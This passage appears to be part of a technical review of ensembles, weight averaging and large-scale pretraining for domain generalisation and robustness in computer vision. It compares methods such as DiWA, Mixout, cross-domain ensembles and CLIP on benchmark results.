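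To make members differ more, one can give each a different version of the image, such as an edge map, or train each on a different source domain. The drawback of the second approach is that each network sees only part of the data. Suppose three networks trained on pooled data each have error variance *v*, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. Averaging them reduces the variance to 0.73*v*. If training on single domains doubles each network's variance and lowers the correlation to 0.2, the average has a variance of 2*v*(0.2 + 0.8/3), or 0.93*v*, so the ensemble is worse even though its members' errors are much less correlated.

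Thopalli, Katoch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Multi-Domain Generalization through Domain Re-labeling*, suspected that the supplied domain labels often divide the data badly. They first tested this with Group DRO. When they replaced the supplied domains with clusters of similar features and added a loss term, Group DRO's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 86.7% on PACS and from 76.7% to 79.8% on VLCS.

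Their ensemble, MulDEns, has three networks and regroups the data as it trains. Each training step works as follows:

- Every network computes the gradient of its loss on a batch pooled from all the source domains.
- The algorithm takes one further batch from each domain and computes each network's gradient on that too. The dot product of a network's two gradients is large when a training step on the pooled batch would also reduce the loss on the further batch. Each further batch goes to the network with the largest dot product.
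- Each network updates its parameters to reduce two losses: its loss on the pooled batch, and the loss it would have on its assigned batches after a trial step.

All three networks therefore learn from every domain but specialise in different parts of the data. MulDEns averaged 71.2% on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, compared with 68.9% for ERM. DMG, an earlier method that learns a separate mask over the network's neurons for each source domain, averaged 67.9%. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, MulDEns reached 94.6% on a hospital not used in training, more than ten points above ERM.

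It is unclear how much of this comes from the regrouping, because Thopalli and colleagues left an ordinary three-network ensemble out of their main comparison. The ordinary six-network ensemble of Arpit and colleagues averaged 71.5% on the same four datasets. It takes twice as much computation per prediction as MulDEns but needs no special training procedure or domain labels.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

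An ensemble of *M* networks takes *M* times as much computation for each prediction. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of the networks to produce a single one. For a network *f* with parameters θᵢ close to the average θ̄,

$$f(x;\theta_i)\approx f(x;\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\bar\theta)^{\top}(\theta_i-\bar\theta)$$

When we average both sides over the members, the differences θᵢ − θ̄ sum to zero, so the last term disappears. The averaged network therefore gives nearly the same output as the ensemble, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the members.

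Averaging models whose weights are far apart can produce a useless model. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*), which equals *x*. Its input weights are 1 and −1, and so are its output weights. Swapping the units changes both pairs to −1 and 1, and the network still computes *x*. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes every weight zero, so the output is zero for any input.

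Networks trained from unrelated random starts can have many of their corresponding units in different positions. Fine-tuning from one pretrained network usually keeps corresponding units in similar roles, and the loss then stays low along the straight line between the fine-tuned networks' weights. Ramé and colleagues found that they also had to start the final layer from the same values and keep settings such as the learning rate within a moderate range. Otherwise, the averaged network could do worse than the individual networks.

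#### Along one training run

Combining models from different steps of a single training run takes the least compute. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the parameters from every step between the point where the loss on held-back source data stops falling and the point where it has clearly begun to rise. Its mean accuracy over the five datasets was 66.9%, which the paper compared with an earlier ERM result of 63.3%. Later runs of ERM by Arpit and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues reached 64.0% and 64.6%, so the real gain is probably two to three points.

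SWAD has three extra settings for finding the start and end of the averaging period. Arpit and colleagues dropped them and averaged from near the start of training to the end, which gave 66.5%. Averaging also made it easier to decide when to stop training. On TerraIncognita, the rank correlation during a run between accuracy on held-back source data and accuracy on the unseen domain was between 0.03 and 0.30 for ordinary networks and between 0.52 and 0.90 for averaged ones.

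Researchers disagree about why combining models helps. Cha and colleagues attribute it to flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They proved an upper bound on the target loss with three terms: the worst source loss among nearby parameters, the difference between the source and target distributions, and a term that depends on the amount of data. Ramé and colleagues object that flatness does not reduce the difference between distributions, which may be the largest term. They also point out that SAM, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, does worse on unseen domains than weight averaging.

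The variance explanation has the advantage of predicting a case where averaging fails. On Colored MNIST, averaging networks from a single training run lowered average accuracy from 51.7% to 50.3%. The flatness theorem doesn't apply there because it assumes the same rule links input to label in every domain. Averaged networks may well be flatter too, but flatness alone doesn't explain when averaging helps.

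#### Across training runs

Sets of parameters from one training run are quite similar. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (Ding, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes model soups, which instead average the parameters of networks fine-tuned separately with different settings. A "greedy" soup adds networks one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data improves. Researchers have also made soups from adversarially trained networks.

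Ramé and colleagues' Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) applies the same idea to domain generalisation. The table gives the average ResNet-50 accuracy they reported on the five datasets. For the last column, they first trained the final layer with the rest of the network frozen, then started every run from that layer.

| Method | Training runs combined | Networks per prediction | Random final layer | Final layer trained first |
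|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Weight average along one run | 1 | 1 | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Output ensemble | 20 | 20 | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| DiWA | 20 | 1 | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| DiWA | 60 | 1 | 67.1% | 68.0% |

A single training run is enough for most of the improvement. With a random final layer, averaging the weights along one run gained 2.0 points, while the output ensemble gained 2.5 but needed 20 times the computation per prediction. DiWA matches the ensemble with only one network's computation per prediction, but 60 runs is a lot of training for an extra 0.5 to 0.9 points.

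Bad runs can also lower the accuracy of the averaged network. With randomly initialised final layers, averaging all 20 networks gave 48.9% accuracy on TerraIncognita, and the greedy selection raised this to 50.5%.

The domain-label objectives are useful here as a source of variety. With the art images of OfficeHome as the target, averaging 20 ERM runs gave 67.3% accuracy, while averaging a mixture of runs trained with ERM, CORAL and Mixup (which blends pairs of images) gave 68.4%. The 1.1-point gain is small, but it is in the direction the correlation formula predicts.

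Output averaging and weight averaging also work together. The "ensemble of averages" of Arpit and colleagues averages the weights along each of six training runs, then averages the outputs of the six resulting networks. It scored 68.0% with ResNet-50, 1.2 points more than their ensemble of ordinary networks.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, for each source domain and then averaged the copies. When each copy trained only on its own domain, the averaged network scored 54.8% on TerraIncognita, compared with 59.7% for ERM on pooled data, and 85.9% on OfficeHome, compared with 83.2%. When each copy also trained on images from other domains that it already classified with confidence, accuracy rose to 61.4% on TerraIncognita and 87.3% on OfficeHome. Copies that specialise in one domain therefore seem to need some data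 from the others.

### Weighting the members by similarity to the target

The combinations above are fixed before the model is used on the target domain. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses unlabelled target images to set each member's weight. The method, LADDER, trains two encoders, one for features that predict the label and one for features that describe a domain's style, such as the habitat around a wildlife camera. It then freezes both and fits a separate classifier for each source domain.

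At test time, LADDER measures the distance *d*ₑ between the distribution of style features in the target images and that in each source domain *e*. It keeps the *K* nearest source domains and gives their classifiers the weights

$$w_e=\frac{\exp(-d_e/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d_j/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over those *K* domains and τ controls how strongly distance matters. For distances of 1, 2 and 4, the weights are about 71%, 26% and 3.5% when τ = 1. They are 38%, 34% and 28% when τ = 10, which is close to a plain average.

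This could reduce the error that the models share, which equal weighting does not remove. If the correct labelling rule differs between forests and deserts, a network for an unseen forest should rely mostly on forest cameras. The method assumes that domains with a similar style also have similar labelling rules. That can be false, for example when two hospitals use the same scanner but treat very different populations.

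LADDER also needs source domains that resemble the target. Its theoretical error limit includes the term (*K*/*E*)^(1/*d*), where *E* is the number of source domains and *d* is the number of dimensions along which style varies. With *K* = 1 and *d* = 2, this term is 0.58 for three source domains and 0.10 for 100, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The method therefore suits collections with many cameras or regions better than it suits PACS. Jiang and colleagues report higher overall and group-averaged accuracy on the iWildCam animal photos and the FMoW satellite images.

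They call this domain generalisation because no parameter of the networks changes at test time. But the method needs a set of target images before its first prediction, so its problem is easier than the one the other methods face and is close to domain adaptation.

### Accuracy and cost with 18 networks

*High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one training run can match an ensemble. At each training step, Mixout temporarily resets a new random selection of the network's parameters to their pretrained values and updates only the rest, so training goes through many different partial networks. Predictions come from one network whose parameters approximate the average over all the selections. The researchers got the best results with replacement rates of 80% for ResNet-50, where they replaced whole convolutional filters, and 90% for ViT-S/16, a small vision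 transformer.

The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, with costs relative to one ERM run.

| Network and method | Training cost | Prediction cost | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | | | | |
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 87.7% | 79.6% | 70.5% | 52.6% | 48.5% | 67.8% |
| Output ensemble | 18 | 18 | 89.1% | 80.0% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 68.8% |
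| DiWA | 18 | 1 | 89.2% | 79.8% | 71.7% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 69.0% |
| Mixout | 0.73 | 1 | 87.9% | 79.4% | 72.1% | 58.4% | 47.7% | 69.1% |
| **ViT-S/16** | | | | | | | | |
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 86.0% | 79.8% | 71.1% | 42.3% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
| Output ensemble | 18 | 18 | 87.9% | 81.0% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| DiWA | 18 | 1 | 88.4% | 80.5% | 73.0% | 45.1% | 48.4% | 67.1% |
| Mixout | 0.69 | 1 | 86.8% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 66.3% |

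The output ensemble beat ERM on all five datasets with both networks, but only by 1.0 point on average with ResNet-50 and 1.6 with the transformer. Arpit and colleagues found a larger gain of 2.8 points with six networks, probably because their ERM baseline was weaker. It scored 64.0%, compared with 67.8% here with ResNet-50. Gains from the domain-label objectives were also smaller over stronger baselines.

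Mixout has the highest ResNet-50 average because of one dataset, TerraIncognita, where it beat ERM by 5.8 points and the ensemble by 4.3. Without that dataset, ERM averages 71.6%, Mixout 71.8%, DiWA 72.3% and the ensemble 72.5%. With the transformer, Mixout averages less than both 18-run methods. Mixout's averages are slightly higher when calculated from the same study's separate results for each target domain, at 69.2% and 66.7%, but the ranking stays the same.

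Aminbeidokhti and colleagues built the ensemble from the 18 networks they had trained while searching for the best settings for ERM. A developer who runs such a search can therefore combine the resulting networks without any extra training. Mixout needed its own search, which included the replacement rate.

Within a run, it saves computation by skipping some of the parameter gradients. A training step consists of three calculations of similar size: the prediction, the gradients passed back through the layers, and the gradients for the parameters. Skipping 80% of the third leaves 2.2 parts out of 3, or about 73% of the arithmetic, though actual training time may fall by less.

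At prediction time, an output ensemble runs 18 networks for every image, whereas DiWA and Mixout run one. DiWA's average score was also slightly higher than the ensemble's with both networks, so there is little reason to use the output ensemble here.

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues explain Mixout as an ensemble of partial networks, and some of their evidence supports this. On OfficeHome, pairs of partial networks disagreed on 28% of images from the source domains and 43% from the unseen art domain, which fits the idea that variance grows as images differ more from the training data. With ResNet-50, Mixout scored 72.1% on OfficeHome when the mask changed during training and 67.3% when it stayed fixed.

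Averaging the outputs of 100 partial networks on the unseen art images gave accuracy about one percentage point lower than the single final network. If averaging fully explained the single network's gain, the explicit average should have done at least as well. Keeping useful pretrained features may account for part of the gain.

### An ensemble or one larger network

A developer with enough compute to run several networks could run one larger network instead. A fair comparison would give both options the same pretraining data and total computation. Arpit and colleagues measured the gain from ensembling with three pretrained networks, averaged over the five datasets, but did not make this comparison.

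| Network | Parameters | Pretraining images | ERM | Ensemble of six | Weight average along one run | Ensemble of six weight averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 1.2 million | 64.0% | 66.8% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25 million | 1 billion | 67.7% | 71.1% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| RegNetY-16GF | 81 million | 3.6 billion | 70.6% | 74.7% | 75.6% | 76.6% |

A single RegNetY-16GF beat an ensemble of six ResNet-50 networks by 3.8 points, with 81 million parameters against their combined 150 million. Network size can't explain the whole gap, because the RegNetY-16GF was also pretrained on about 3,000 times as many images. A single ResNeXt-50 with better pretraining, which has the same number of parameters as one ResNet-50, still beat the ensemble by 0.9 points, so better pretraining helped more than adding five networks.

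Ensembles still help when the networks are stronger. The gain from combining six ordinary networks rose from 2.8 points with ResNet-50 to 3.4 with ResNeXt-50 and 4.1 with RegNetY-16GF. For the two stronger networks, averaging the weights from a single training run gave higher accuracy than the six-network ensemble and needed a sixth of the computation per prediction. Combining six such averages added another 1.0 to 1.5 points. On these figures, a developer with a limited budget should choose the best pretrained network available, average its weights during training, and add further networks only if about one more point of accuracy is worth six times the computation per prediction.

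## What is a cross-domain ensemble, and how was it tested?

The networks in an ordinary deep ensemble all receive the same image, so a distortion that causes errors in one often causes errors in the others. A cross-domain ensemble gives each network a differently processed version of the image, such as its edges or a blurred copy. *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (Yeo, Kar and Zamir, 2021) proposed this design and tested it against image distortions and attacks.

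They call the processed versions middle domains because each one comes between the input image and the prediction. All the networks learn from one dataset, so these domains are not separate data sources. Yeo's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Making Computer Vision Models Robust and Adaptive*, which includes the paper and further results, leaves training on several source domains to future work.

### From one image to eight predictions

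In the main tests, the networks predict a value for every pixel in a photo of an indoor scene. The three tasks are depth (the distance to the camera), surface normals (the direction each surface faces) and reshading (how the scene would look under a new light). The usual approach is to train a network to predict the answer directly from the colour image.

A change in brightness alters every input to a network that takes raw pixels. Edges depend on differences between neighbouring pixels, so adding 20 to every pixel value leaves them unchanged as long as no value passes the maximum. A network that receives only edges should therefore be less affected by a brighter image. But it has less information, and noise can create false edges. Since the developer doesn't know which distortions the model will encounter, Yeo and colleagues use seven middle domains at once.

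| Middle domain | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 2D edges | Canny edge detector, without the usual step that thins each edge |
| Laplace edges | A filter that responds to sudden changes in brightness |
| Greyscale | The average of the red, green and blue values |
| Embossed | Four filters that emphasise changes in different directions |
| Low-pass | A Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail |
| Sharpened | The original image plus its difference from the blurred copy |
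| Wavelet | Wavelet coefficients at three scales, enlarged to the size of the image |

These standard calculations need no labels and take little computing time. Together with a network that takes the original image as input, they provide eight paths from the image to a prediction.

### Predicting an error as well as a value

The best path varies from image to image and even within one image. Each network therefore gives two numbers for every pixel: a prediction *ẑ* and an estimate of how wrong that prediction may be. The second number, *s*, is the logarithm of the scale *b* of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the familiar bell curve. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct values *z* under this distribution, which up to a constant is

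$$L_{\text{NLL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(e^{-s_n}\,|\hat z_n-z_n|+s_n\Big)$$

Because *e*^(−*s*) equals 1/*b*, a larger scale reduces the penalty for an error but increases the term *s*. For a given error, the loss is lowest when *b* equals the size of that error. For an error of 0.2, the loss is −0.61 when *b* = 0.2, 1.00 when *b* = 0.05 (overconfident), and 0.03 when *b* = 0.8 (overcautious). The network therefore learns to predict the size of its error.

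This works on images like the training data. On distorted images, Yeo and colleagues found that predictions got worse while the estimated uncertainty stayed low. The spread between the members of a deep ensemble had the same fault. They added a second stage of training, called sigma training after the standard deviation √2 *b*, with the loss

$$L_{\text{ST}}=L_{\text{NLL}}^{\text{clean}}+\alpha_1\,\big|\hat z^{0}-\hat z\big|+\alpha_2\,\Big|\,e^{s}-\big|z-\hat z^{0}\big|\,\Big|$$

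The terms with weights α₁ and α₂ apply to distorted images, and *ẑ*⁰ is the network's prediction at the start of this stage. The α₁ term keeps the prediction close to *ẑ*⁰, and the α₂ term moves the scale towards the actual error of *ẑ*⁰. The original loss on clean images keeps the network from forgetting what it has learned. Sigma training thus improves the networks' estimates of their errors on distorted images without making the predictions more accurate.

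### Merging the predictions for one pixel

To combine the paths, Yeo and colleagues weight each prediction by the inverse of its estimated variance:

$$\hat z=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{-2s_j}\,\hat z_j}{\sum_{j} e^{-2s_j}}$$

The variance of a Laplace distribution is 2*b*², so these weights are proportional to 1/*b*². If the paths' errors are independent and average zero, and the estimated variances are right, these weights give the smallest expected squared error of any weighted average.

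The table shows the calculation for one pixel with invented numbers. The true depth is 2.0 metres, and noise in the image has affected the direct path most.

| Path | Predicted depth | Scale *b* | 1/*b*² | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.8 m | 0.4 | 6.25 | 4.8% |
| 2D edges | 1.7 m | 0.2 | 25 | 19.0% |
| Low-pass | 2.1 m | 0.1 | 100 | 76.2% |

The merged prediction is 2.06 metres. A plain average would give 2.2 metres, and the best single path gives 2.1. The ensemble merges predictions separately for each pixel, so the final depth map can take one part of the scene mostly from the edge path and another mostly from the low-pass path.

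If the direct path is just as wrong but overconfident, with *b* = 0.05, its weight rises to 400, or 76% of the total, and the merged depth becomes 2.61 metres, which is worse than the plain average. Inverse-variance merging therefore depends on good uncertainty estimates, as Yeo and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who can make one wrong path look certain may not need to fool the others.

### Results on corrupted images

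Yeo and colleagues trained the networks for the pixel tasks on Taskonomy, a collection of four million photos of indoor scenes. For testing, they applied 11 artificial distortions from a standard set called Common Corruptions, each at five intensities: shot noise, speckle noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, glass blur, contrast, brightness, saturation, JPEG compression, pixelation and spatter. They left out snow, frost, fog and distortions that change the geometry of the scene.

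They also left out Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, which they had used for sigma training. The networks had not been trained on the remaining corruptions, but some, such as speckle noise and defocus blur, were similar to those two. The choice of corruptions for sigma training seems to matter little. In Yeo's thesis, a four-path ensemble had similar errors on nine other corruptions when sigma training used speckle noise and pixelation, or pixelation and Gaussian blur.

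Averaged over the 11 corruptions, the cross-domain ensemble had lower errors than a deep ensemble of eight networks in all three tasks. It also beat a single network trained on images in varied artistic styles and an adversarially trained network. These two were the strongest of the other methods, so some of the benefit of adversarial training carried over to ordinary distortions.

Yeo and colleagues also tested a single network that received the original image and all seven middle domains together. It was less robust than the ensemble, even though it had the same information. Such a network can come to depend on a few cues that work well on clean images, because nothing in its training forces it to use every cue. Training a separate network for each cue prevents this.

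The image classification ensemble had a simpler design. Eight ResNet-50 networks each learned from one version of the clean ImageNet photos, and the ensemble averaged their output probabilities with equal weights. It used no sigma training, so comparing it with an ordinary eight-network ensemble gives a fairly direct measure of what the middle domains add. ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption. The mean corruption error takes a model's error on each kind as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the 15 percentages. The CIFAR figures are ordinary error rates.

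| Test (lower is better) | One network | Deep ensemble | Cross-domain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean error | 24.4% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error | 76.2 | 70.4 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, error | 48.6% | 44.1% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 26.3% | 23.3% | 20.7% |

On ImageNet-C, ordinary ensembling accounts for 5.8 points of the total improvement of 8.4, and the middle domains add the other 2.6. Those 2.6 points are spread very unevenly across the types of corruption. Almost a third of them come from pixelated images, on which the cross-domain ensemble scored 54.4 and the deep ensemble 66.4 (lower is better). Pixelation, contrast and glass blur together account for 60%. On Gaussian noise the difference was only 0.8 points, and on zoom blur the deep ensemble was slightly better.

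This would be expected if a middle domain helps only with distortions that it filters out. Without pixelation, the average advantage over a deep ensemble falls to 1.9 points. That is still a gain for the same number of networks, but a developer who expects mostly motion blur would notice little difference, since the gain there was 0.5 points.

### Which parts of the method matter

In the pixel tasks, the cross-domain ensemble used two kinds of extra training, sigma training and a consistency loss. The loss checks a prediction by converting it into another quantity, for example by calculating the shading implied by the predicted depth. Yeo gave the deep ensemble both kinds of training and repeated the corruption test on reshading. The cross-domain ensemble still had lower errors, with either equal or inverse-variance weights, so the extra training doesn't explain its whole advantage.

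Even without either kind of extra training, the cross-domain ensemble did better than the ordinary deep ensemble in almost every comparison. Inverse-variance merging did much better than equal weighting in the pixel tasks. It did about as well as, or better than, a separate network trained to do the merging, and unlike that network, it can work with any number of paths.

Adding paths helped the cross-domain ensemble more than the deep ensemble. Yeo and colleagues averaged the results over every combination of each size, from one path to eight. As paths were added, the deep ensemble's error soon stopped falling, while the cross-domain ensemble's error with inverse-variance merging kept falling. This agrees with the correlation formula for ensembles. Yeo and colleagues add that a distortion can also increase the error shared by all the members, and that a cue that filters out the distortion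 may avoid this increase.

They describe the method as insensitive to the choice of middle domains, because the average combination of each size beat a deep ensemble of that size. Some cues still worked better than others. In Yeo's thesis, the low-pass path was the best single path for all three tasks. The best pair was low-pass and direct for depth and reshading, and low-pass and embossed for surface normals.

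Yeo and colleagues also found that different cues helped with different corruptions, with the low-pass path helping most with noise and the sharpened path with contrast. For surface normals, the sharpened path was the last to enter the best combination across all corruptions, even though it was the most useful for contrast. Choosing cues by their average performance could therefore exclude the one needed for a particular corruption. They left automatically selecting or learning middle domains to future work.

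### Results on another dataset

Yeo's thesis also includes a test on images from a new source, which is different from artificially corrupting photos from a familiar one. The networks trained on Taskonomy made predictions, without further training, for 1,227 images from Replica, a set of detailed 3D reconstructions of indoor scenes. The table gives the mean absolute errors, multiplied by 100, with no added distortion.

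| Dataset and task | One network | Deep ensemble | Cross-domain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskonomy, surface normals | 4.59 | 4.45 | 4.69 |
| Taskonomy, reshading | 6.81 | 6.47 | 6.79 |
| Taskonomy, depth | 2.19 | 2.21 | 2.30 |
| Replica, surface normals | 4.41 | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| Replica, reshading | 8.87 | 8.51 | 8.45 |
| Replica, depth | 2.52 | 1.93 | 1.98 |

The cross-domain ensemble was more robust to corruptions but slightly less accurate on clean Taskonomy images, where its errors were 4% to 5% higher than the deep ensemble's. On Replica the two ensembles were almost equal. The cross-domain ensemble was 2% better on surface normals, 1% better on reshading and 3% worse on depth.

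The thesis also judges predictions indirectly, by converting them into another quantity, and the cross-domain ensemble looks much better on this test. When shading was calculated from the surface normals predicted for Replica, the cross-domain ensemble had an error of 9.5, compared with 19.6 for the deep ensemble. Nearly all of this difference comes from the consistency loss, since a deep ensemble with that loss scored 9.9.

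Replica was not a hard test, since even the single network predicted surface normals with lower error on Replica than on Taskonomy. Yeo and colleagues did not test the method on anything like PACS, where moving from photos to sketches is a much larger change. Their results are good evidence of robustness to artificial corruptions but provide little evidence about unfamiliar domains.

### The attack test

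Yeo and colleagues attacked the pixel-task networks with the iterative fast gradient sign method, which is projected gradient descent starting from the original image. They used perturbation limits of ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, where 8 is the common bound.

The next table gives the errors at ε = 16, again multiplied by 100. The last row is a baseline that ignores the input and makes the same guess for every image, with that guess fitted to the training data.

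| Method | Surface normals | Reshading | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 14.4 | 34.4 | 9.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 15.7 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| Cross-domain ensemble, equal weights | 13.2 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Cross-domain ensemble, inverse variance | 12.8 | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| Adversarially trained network | 5.5 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Fixed guess | 16.2 | 21.6 | 8.0 |

The deep ensemble was no better than a single network in any task. The cross-domain ensemble had lower errors than both, but the attack still made its errors roughly three times as large as on clean images. On reshading, at this attack strength, it did slightly worse than the fixed guess, which ignores the image. The adversarially trained network had less than half the cross-domain ensemble's error in every task.

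The cross-domain ensemble's advantage over a deep ensemble sometimes disappears under weaker attacks. At ε = 2, the error on surface normals was 7.6 for the cross-domain ensemble and 7.5 for the deep ensemble. On reshading, the errors were 15.6 and 15.7.

Yeo and colleagues conclude that using different cues makes it harder to find one change that causes errors in every path. This is plausible because each cue removes or weakens some changes to the image. Raising a pixel's red value by 8 and lowering its green value by 8 leaves the greyscale image unchanged, and a fine checkerboard pattern mostly disappears from the low-pass image. Smooth patterns remain in the low-pass image but have little effect on the edge maps.

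An attacker could still combine a smooth pattern of strength 8 with a fine pattern of strength 8 and stay within ε = 16. Halving the strength of each pattern might not weaken the attack much, because the single network's error on surface normals was already 13.0 at ε = 8, compared with 14.4 at ε = 16.

#### How strong the attack was

The attack took few steps. Yeo's thesis gives the number as the smaller of 4 + ε and 1.25ε, which is 20 steps at ε = 16, 10 at ε = 8 and 5 at ε = 4. Each step changed a pixel value by 1, so at ε = 16 a pixel needed 16 steps in the same direction to reach the limit, which left four for further adjustment. The researchers describe no restarts from other points and no attack designed for the ensemble.

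The attack appears to have missed the worst changes, because the adversarially trained network's reshading error fell from 9.4 at ε = 2 to 8.1 at ε = 8. The true worst-case error can't fall when the limit rises, since an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 could reuse any change that stayed within 2. The network had trained on examples made by this same attack, so it may have learned to resist this attack in particular. Its measured errors are therefore probably too low as well, and the exact gap between it and the cross-domain ensemble is uncertain.

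The thesis does not define the loss whose gradient the attack followed. It could be the error of the final merged prediction, with gradients passing through the uncertainties, or something simpler, such as the sum of the separate paths' errors. It is therefore unclear from the published description whether the attack was designed to change the weights at all.

The attack probably used each ensemble's own gradients. At ε = 16, the deep ensemble had larger errors than the single network in all three tasks. It would probably have had smaller errors than that network if the researchers had made the adversarial images on the single network and reused them.

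This missing detail affects one of the paper's conclusions. Inverse-variance merging resisted the attack better than equal weighting, and Yeo and colleagues infer that the uncertainty outputs gave the attack nothing extra to exploit. But the same result could occur if the attack did not target the uncertainties. Damaged paths might then have high uncertainty, as they do on corrupted images, and so receive less weight in the merge. In the depth example above, an attacker could have moved the merged prediction from 2.06 to 2.61 metres by changing only the uncertainties.

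Yeo and colleagues also address the concern that their method works by gradient masking, or hiding useful gradients. They point out that every operation that produces a middle domain is deterministic and differentiable, which rules out random transformations and steps with no usable gradient, two common causes of masking. Most of the middle domains are simple weighted sums of pixel values, so gradients pass through them easily.

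A gradient that exists everywhere can still guide an attack poorly. If one path has 76% of the weight, most of the gradient of the merged error comes from that path. As the attack damages that path, its uncertainty may rise and the weight may shift to another, so an attack with only 20 steps could use them up switching between paths. Whether this happened is unknown, but an attack with more steps, several random starts and a loss that targets all the paths together would reveal it. A thorough test would also include an attack that tries to make the worst path confident.

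No one appears to have published a re-test of the method with a stronger attack. Yeo's thesis, two years later, repeats the original attack results and adds only the figures for equal weighting. Stronger attacks have overturned the claims made for other ensemble defences, so the errors reported here are best read as a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do.

Later work has used the method for ordinary distribution shift. *Scaling the Modalities in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Kar, 2025) lists cross-domain ensembles among several techniques for building networks that label images automatically. Those labels then serve as training data for larger models that handle many types of input. Robustness to distorted images is valuable for this purpose even when nobody is trying to fool the network.

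## Are models trained on web-scale data already robust to new domains?

The methods described so far learn from a few source domains. Web-scale datasets contain hundreds of millions of images, including photographs, paintings, cartoons and logos, so few styles should be completely new to a model pretrained on them. If this variety is enough to make the model robust, developers can start from a large pretrained model instead of using special methods for new domains.

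### The evidence for relying on pretraining

CLIP, the usual example, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give similar outputs for an image and its caption. To classify images "zero-shot", meaning without further training, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose caption matches it best.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested an open version of CLIP on PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The model classified 97.0% of the images correctly without training on any of them. ResNet-50 networks trained on three PACS domains and tested on the fourth reach about 88%.

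A harder test uses distortions that are rare on the web. Blurred and noisy pictures are common there, so models trained on web-scale data have already seen the kinds of distortion in ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted photos. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photo as a mosaic of other photos. With 16 classes to choose from, the best model averaged 67.5% accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. The best human results for each distortion averaged 55.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

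Some models therefore perform well on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. But training one of the models on these six distortions still raised its average from 57% to 88%. This robustness may not come mainly from web data. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of 14 million images, scored 47.1%, while one of similar size pretrained on web images scored 36.4%, although the web-pretrained model divided each image into coarser patches.

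### Near-copies and shared styles

CLIP's PACS score could mean that CLIP recognises objects in unfamiliar styles, or that it saw many sketches and cartoons in training. Training data has sample contamination if it contains copies or near-copies of the test images, and domain contamination if it contains other images in the same style. If a test image is a sketch of a giraffe, a pencil drawing of a zebra in the training data causes domain contamination but not sample contamination.

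*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which some of the same researchers removed near-copies of several test sets from CLIP's training data and retrained the model. At least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images, or more than 11 million, were renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art, so the retrained model's good results were weaker evidence of real robustness than they had seemed.

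### Retraining CLIP without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on photographs alone to measure the effect of domain contamination. They started with LAION-200M, a dataset of 200 million captioned web images without near-duplicates, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand. They classed images with fine surface texture as natural, images with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixed cases, such as collages, as ambiguous.

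They used 13,000 of the labelled images to train domain classifiers built on an existing CLIP model, and kept the best one for each type. They set strict thresholds, so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural were natural, and likewise for renditions. As a result, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions, but this still left 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition.

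The classifiers also showed that the usual test sets contained images from the wrong domain. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from DomainNet's painting domain, 101 were natural images and 104 were ambiguous. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore made clean versions of 12 test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

The table gives the average accuracy on these clean sets. Each model is a small CLIP (ViT-B/32) trained on about 57 million images.

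| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

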